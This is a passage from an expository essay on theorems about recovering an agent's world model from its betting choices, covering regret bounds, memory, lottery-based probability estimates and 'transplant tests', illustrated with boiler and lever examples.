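This calculation lets Nayebi limit average regret instead of regret for every goal, and include agents that choose at random. The agent may fail completely at a few questions, but then the guarantee applies only to the average error in the recovered probabilities. The guarantee is also loose. With 10,000 attempts per question and an average regret of 0.02, it limits the average error to about 0.05 when the agent sees the full state. With 20 attempts, the limit is at least 0.39 even for a perfect agent.

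An agent that can't see the full state may need memory to keep its regret low. On the two evenings described earlier, the thermometer read 16 degrees, but the walls were warm on one and cold on the other. Suppose that an hour of heating would bring the room to 18 degrees with probability 0.9 when the walls are warm and 0.1 when they are cold. An agent with the same memory on both evenings must bet "yes" with the same probability, q. It makes the worse bet with probability 1 − q on the warm-walled evening and q on the other, an average of one half. Since the multiplier is 0.89, its average regret must be at least 0.44. Any agent that does better must have stored something that distinguishes the two evenings.

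The same argument applies to an agent that doesn't know which of two houses it is in. If its last observation would be the same in both but the better bet differs by a clear margin, it must remember which house it is in to keep its regret low. Of these theorems, this one is the closest to a transplant test. A gap in that test shows that different pasts left an agent in different internal states, whereas Nayebi shows when a successful agent must distinguish those pasts.

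Its memory could still be very simple. Nayebi proves that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same bets and keep only the distinctions they need, their memories must be the same except for their labels. The switching agent and the Bayesian agent in the lever game each stored one bit, "left" in one case and a belief in the other, so this result does not distinguish them.

Simple bets don't reveal exact probabilities either, because a perfect agent bets "yes" whether an event has a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. To estimate the probability, the experimenter can let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose the event has a probability of 0.72 and the experimenter offers ten lotteries, one at a time, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. A perfect agent bets on the event in the seven cases where the lottery's chance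 is 0.65 or lower, so the estimate is 7/10, or 0.7. With K evenly spaced lotteries and average regret δ, the mean squared error of the estimates is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²).

Even perfect answers leave some questions about the environment open. Suppose a boiler has two buttons, each of which lights it on half of days, and the householder can press only one per day. The buttons might both work on the same days, or exactly one might work each day. If the left button worked today, the right one would also have worked in the first case but not in the second. Nayebi uses an example of this form to show that transition probabilities don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

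### What it means to contain a model

These theorems show that an outsider could recover a model from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues state that they have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. A lookup table with the right first action for every question would satisfy their theorem. Anyone could work out the boiler's 35% success rate from the table's entries by noting where the answers change from one cupboard to the other, but no component of the table would store 0.35, and the table could not use that number for anything else.

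Block's machine therefore doesn't contradict the theorems, but it limits what we can conclude from them. They don't show that the agent consults a separate model, as Wentworth's agent structure problem would require, or even that the agent itself could make predictions, which is the weaker requirement used here.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an agent with no memory that sees the full state and has a single reward function, which depends on the state. An outsider initially treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. If the environment has n states and m actions, learning which policy is optimal gives the outsider exactly n log₂ m bits of information.

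An agent that chooses one of m actions in each of n states has m^n possible policies without memory or randomness. Swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best. Ties are rare enough to ignore, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible environments to 1/m^n of them, which gives n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

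With 20 states and five actions, this comes to about 46 bits. A full description of the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy reveals only a small part of it. The agent is still a reactive controller, so its transplant gap is zero, and all the information is in a rule it had before the task began. Harwood and colleagues count this as an implicit world model, but the agent didn't learn it during the task, which is what a transplant test is meant to detect.

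The outsider also has to know that the agent is competent. If we know that an agent plays the lever game perfectly and we see it always pull left, we can infer that the left lever pays. But the agent that always pulls left does the same in environment B, where it earns nothing and the inference would be false. To measure regret directly, an experimenter needs to know the best possible success rate, which usually depends on the probabilities that the questions are meant to reveal. This isn't a problem in a simulator, but in an unfamiliar environment the experimenter may have to assume that the agent is competent.

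An agent with a good model may plan so badly that its regret is too high for the theorem to apply. Some of the agents in the LoCA tests had this problem. Richens and colleagues point out that examining such an agent's internal activity might reveal knowledge that its choices don't.

### Thousands of questions or one comparison

The environment with 20 states and five actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 20 attempts per question, recovering each probability takes 21 questions, or 42,000 in total. An experimenter who halves the remaining range after each answer needs only five questions per probability to find where the agent's choice changes, which reduces the total to 10,000. The agent must start each question in the same internal state so that it can't learn from the earlier ones.

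A transplant test needs only one task and, if nothing is random, one pair of runs. It doesn't assume that the agent is competent. But it gives only a single number, which can be large even for the committing agent, which stores only one word. The thousands of questions give a detailed model of the environment, but they don't separate what the agent learned during the task from what its designer built in.

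Moving an agent also tests a different ability from giving it new goals. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose a house has two temperature displays that always change together. A householder can pursue goals there without knowing which display controls the other, but that knowledge may matter a great deal if somebody disconnects one of them.

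An experimenter could combine the two methods by asking the moved agent and the native the same questions. Suppose the boiler lights on 35% of presses in house A and 60% in house B, and that the moved agent has learned the rate in A and the native the rate in B. On the moved agent's first day in B, its answers would change at r = 7, while the native's would change at r = 12. At r = 7, the moved agent would choose "at most 7", which has only a 2% chance of success in B.

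The newcomer's regret in B is therefore far too high for the original theorem to apply. But Richens and colleagues also prove a version for agents whose choices are nearly optimal according to their own model, whether or not that model is true. The same procedure recovers what the agent believes. It would give 0.35 for the newcomer and 0.60 for the native, and since the two started identical, the difference must come from what they stored during the task. A transplant gap could show that the newcomer's past lowered the score, while these answers would show that one thing the newcomer had wrong was the boiler's success rate. A large enough table could still give both sets of answers, but it would need a row for every question after every history the experimenter might have chosen.
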